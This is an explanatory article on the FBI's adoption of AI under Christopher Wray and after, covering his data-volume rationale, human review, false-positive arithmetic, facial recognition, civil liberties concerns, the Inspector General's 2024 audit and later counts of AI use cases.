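Wray wanted the FBI to use AI because its investigators were collecting more data than they could read. He made this case in McLean on February 29, 2024, in the speech where he also warned about AI and elections. There he announced a five-year strategy for the FBI's intelligence work, based on technology, tradecraft and training, according to the host's account, INSA's *Leadership Breakfast with FBI Director Christopher Wray* (2024). He said one hacking investigation could bring in terabytes of data, which the FBI had to distill quickly to "find the needle in an ever-growing haystack", according to GovCIO Media's *FBI Intel Strategy Includes Using AI to Process Terabytes of Data*. A terabyte of plain text would fill hundreds of millions of pages, though much of the data agents copy in a hacking case is software.

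Wray said this "deluge of data" was more than people could process and act on in time, and that better tools would reduce the risk of missing a warning. The FBI's shortage of cyber staff strengthens the case for these tools. Brett Leatherman, a later head of the Cyber Division, said the FBI could not expand its defensive work without AI, especially while technical staff were so hard to find, according to GovCIO Media's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations*.

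### From collected data to a lead

If hackers break into a hospital, agents collect copies of its servers and logs, which record who connected and when. Software removes duplicates and sorts the rest by date, account or file type. It translates foreign-language messages and may summarize long documents. It also flags anything unusual, such as an account that logs in from two continents within an hour, and an analyst checks the flagged items against the originals.

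Wray described only parts of this general process. He mentioned the volume of data, and sifting through it and translating it faster. He also said AI was useful for spotting intrusions and adversaries' own use of AI. He did not list summaries among his examples, though his word "distill" could cover them. He said the FBI was already doing "plenty of that".

Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the Cyber Division, gave the clearest account of human review eight days later. GovCIO Media quoted her as saying that the FBI wanted to use AI for tasks with "a human still on either end" and needed to validate results so that it didn't jump to conclusions because it had "automated everything". She also thought AI probably still helped cybersecurity more than it helped attackers, a calmer view than Wray usually gave.

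Even with a person at either end of the process, the software does the sorting in between. An analyst can check what it flagged but will rarely see what it passed over, because the software was meant to save people from reading everything. The usual safeguard is for people to read a random sample of the rejected material. Evidence for a trial needs a further check, and Leatherman said the FBI had to preserve the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.

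### Sorting evidence and casting suspicion

How much an error matters depends on what investigators do with the result. Suppose a tool scans 10 million login records, of which 100 belong to an intruder. It catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The analyst has about 10,100 records to check instead of 10 million, but only about 1% of them are the intruder's. The tool can therefore be excellent for deciding what to read first, even though a flag alone is a very poor reason to suspect the person behind a login.

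Most of Wray's examples in McLean involved sorting. An investigator misled by a bad translation can go back to the original, and an intrusion alert usually points to a machine rather than a person. Facial recognition is different because it points to people. The FBI's system compares a photo of an unknown person with stored photos and returns a ranked list of candidates, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Someone can come under investigation solely because the software found a resemblance.

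FBI policy treats a facial recognition match as a lead, not as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. That rule helps only if investigators look for independent evidence. The New York Times reported that Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after a facial recognition match that came with a written warning that it was not probable cause.

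Sorting can also steer an investigation, because a tool that ranks tips affects which ones people read first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the FBI has such a tool. A serious tip ranked near the bottom might wait too long, but people miss tips too. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI about the man who killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, the following month. The FBI later admitted that it had not passed the warning to its Miami office. The fair test of the tool is whether the FBI misses fewer serious tips with it than without it.

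Civil liberties experts raised objections in early 2026, in response to the Justice Department's list of its AI uses rather than to Wray. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop (*DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*) that an algorithm nobody understands could mark any person as suspicious. He was discussing tools such as the one that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, another Justice Department agency, uses to find "atypical" travel. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked whether defense lawyers would be able to search a mass of evidence for material that clears their clients as effectively as prosecutors can search it for material that convicts them.

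In his other objection, Stanley said that nobody will pay people to watch thousands of hours of video from hundreds of cameras, but an AI can watch all of it. The expense of human review has therefore protected privacy in practice, even where the law did not. Wray treated the FBI's inability to read everything it collects as a problem to solve. He was surely right about investigations that already have a court's approval, but solving the problem also removes this protection from data about people whom nobody suspects.

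### What Wray told other audiences

Wray was more cautious before the McLean speech. At mWISE in September 2023, he said the FBI was still working out how it could use AI ethically and legally, according to Khabarhub, a Nepali news site. He had spoken to the Atlanta Press Club on June 20, 2023, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In Atlanta speech, FBI director defends bureau’s work* (2023). Rough Draft Atlanta reported that the second half of that speech was about AI, but its account concerns the FBI's efforts to stop criminals who use it. To illustrate the danger, Wray cited a rise in cybercrime losses from $6.9 billion to $10.3 billion in a year, though those figures cover all cybercrime, not only crimes involving AI.

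In June 2024 Wray testified to Senate appropriators about the FBI's 2025 budget. According to Rev's transcript, *FBI Director Christopher Wray Testifies on the 2025 Budget*, he compared AI to social media, which he said had worked as a "gigantic bullhorn" for foreign disinformation. He said AI was "actually pretty good at detecting AI" but expected American companies to do most of the detecting. He did not describe any use of AI by the FBI. His highest priority was $85.4 million to restore 270 positions, and he also wanted better pay for cyber specialists.

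This was only about three months after he had announced a strategy with technology as one of its three elements, and the written statement he filed in July did not mention the FBI using AI either. He may have left it out because the hearing was about budget cuts. Wray said the 2024 budget had left the FBI with about 1,000 positions it could not fill, and promising that software would help might have weakened his case for restoring them. The FBI may also not have had much to describe yet. That September his deputy, Paul Abbate, said the FBI was using technology "in basic ways" and looking at more advanced ones, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Counting on AI to Find the Needle in the Haystack*.

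### The Inspector General's audit

The best evidence of how far the FBI had got with AI is *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), published it in December 2024, a month before Wray left office. A 2022 law had told intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and had ordered the audit, so the auditors mainly examined what was holding the FBI back and did not test whether its tools were accurate.

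They concluded that the FBI was in the "early stages" of adopting AI for intelligence work. It had shown initiative by setting up an AI Ethics Council in 2021 and starting a full inventory of its AI uses. But it did not begin interviewing its divisions and field offices about their AI needs until November 2023, and it had not finished by September 2024. This means Wray announced the strategy before the FBI had worked out what it wanted AI to do. The FBI published its general AI policy in October 2024, almost two years after it began drafting one. As of September 2024, it also had not sent Congress a report on its AI efforts that was due in June 2023.

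The main administrative obstacles were funding and staffing. FBI employees told the auditors that other intelligence agencies had research budgets for testing new technology and the FBI did not, which made it hard to justify spending on unproven tools. Private companies paid technical staff far more. Many people with the right skills could not pass the background investigation, and technical staff who did join had fewer chances of promotion than agents. Wray had told the senators about the pay problem, but he had not asked them for a research budget.

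The FBI's computer systems were another obstacle, because old systems are difficult to connect to AI tools and the FBI has to move data and software between three levels of classification. Vendors can also build AI into a product without telling the buyer. Few vendors supply a list of a product's components, and without one, FBI employees might unknowingly use AI that the Ethics Council has never reviewed.

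The council had become a bottleneck. Between January 2022 and July 2024 it approved 20 uses of AI, taking an average of 40 days for each, but only one of those approvals came in 2024. That year the FBI paused all but urgent reviews while it waited for new federal rules. By July, 17 proposals had been waiting for an average of 173 days, and the longest wait was 302 days.

The next month Wray's chief of staff, Jonathan Lenzner, said the FBI was "adhering to strict governance standards", according to the podcast transcript on Audioboom. The backlog is consistent with his claim, since a pause in approvals delays new tools without letting unreviewed ones through. A better reason to doubt him is that the FBI at first exempted AI on its national security systems from the council's review. It dropped the exemption only in anticipation of a White House memorandum issued in October 2024. Some of the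 intelligence tools that Wray's strategy was meant to promote may therefore have gone into use without that review.

Wray's claim that the FBI was already doing "plenty" with AI was probably true of translation and searching, since the Justice Department's Inspector General did not find that the FBI lacked AI tools. It would be misleading as a description of the whole agency, because the FBI had told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that it lacked technical understanding of how generative AI applied to its mission.

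### From 19 uses to more than 140

The FBI's reported uses of AI have grown quickly in number since Wray left. The Justice Department's public inventory listed 19 FBI uses for 2024 and 50 for 2025, 27 of them for law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said the bureau had 139 approved uses, covering "all manner of risk" (FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026)). By October the director, Kash Patel, put the figure above 140, according to WFMD's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026).

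Noyes and Patel counted kinds of use, not how much the FBI uses AI. Under the definition in the Inspector General's audit, a use case can be something an agency is still designing or buying, so a small trial and a tool issued to every agent would each count as one. Neither official published a breakdown.

The figures also don't give a reliable growth rate. Noyes counted every approved use, while the Justice Department acknowledged withholding some information from its public inventory, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Some of the rise from 19 to 50 may reflect better reporting. The three entries clearly labeled as facial recognition in the 2025 inventory all had 2025 start dates, although the FBI had reportedly used the technology for years.

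None of these counts measures results. In September 2026, Deputy Director Christopher Raia said the FBI was using AI to identify threats and act on them faster (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, 2026). Patel gave a more specific example, saying that the FBI now analyzes tips from the public immediately, where 50 people once had to call 50 others over three days. He blamed earlier leaders for putting "a band-aid over a band-aid". The auditors did find outdated systems, but Patel was praising his own work, and some of the gain may come from putting all the tips in one database, which doesn't require AI. Figures on how many serious tips the software ranks too low, and how many harmless ones it ranks too high, would be much better evidence of how well it works.

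Outsiders know least about the AI uses that could most affect people's rights. The 2025 inventory listed nine FBI uses already in operation that the government calls "high-impact" because they can significantly affect rights or safety. The FBI had not reported completing the required risk checks for any of them. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that outsiders had no real insight into the quality of the AI. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found the descriptions vague, and one entry described a tool's output only as "text".

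FBI officials describe a more careful process. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities* reported that every use goes through a privacy assessment and the Ethics Council, and quoted an FBI official named Schiliro as saying the bureau had been "very cautious". Noyes said a review board tests each use, and that some go "back to the drawing board". These accounts could be accurate even though the public record contains no test results, because an agency can test a tool without publishing them.

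Federal rules required agencies to document the checks on high-impact AI by April 3, 2026 and to stop using any tool that did not comply. The Justice Department missed the deadline. In August it still had not posted an updated inventory, so the public could not tell whether the FBI had finished checking those nine uses or was continuing them without the checks.
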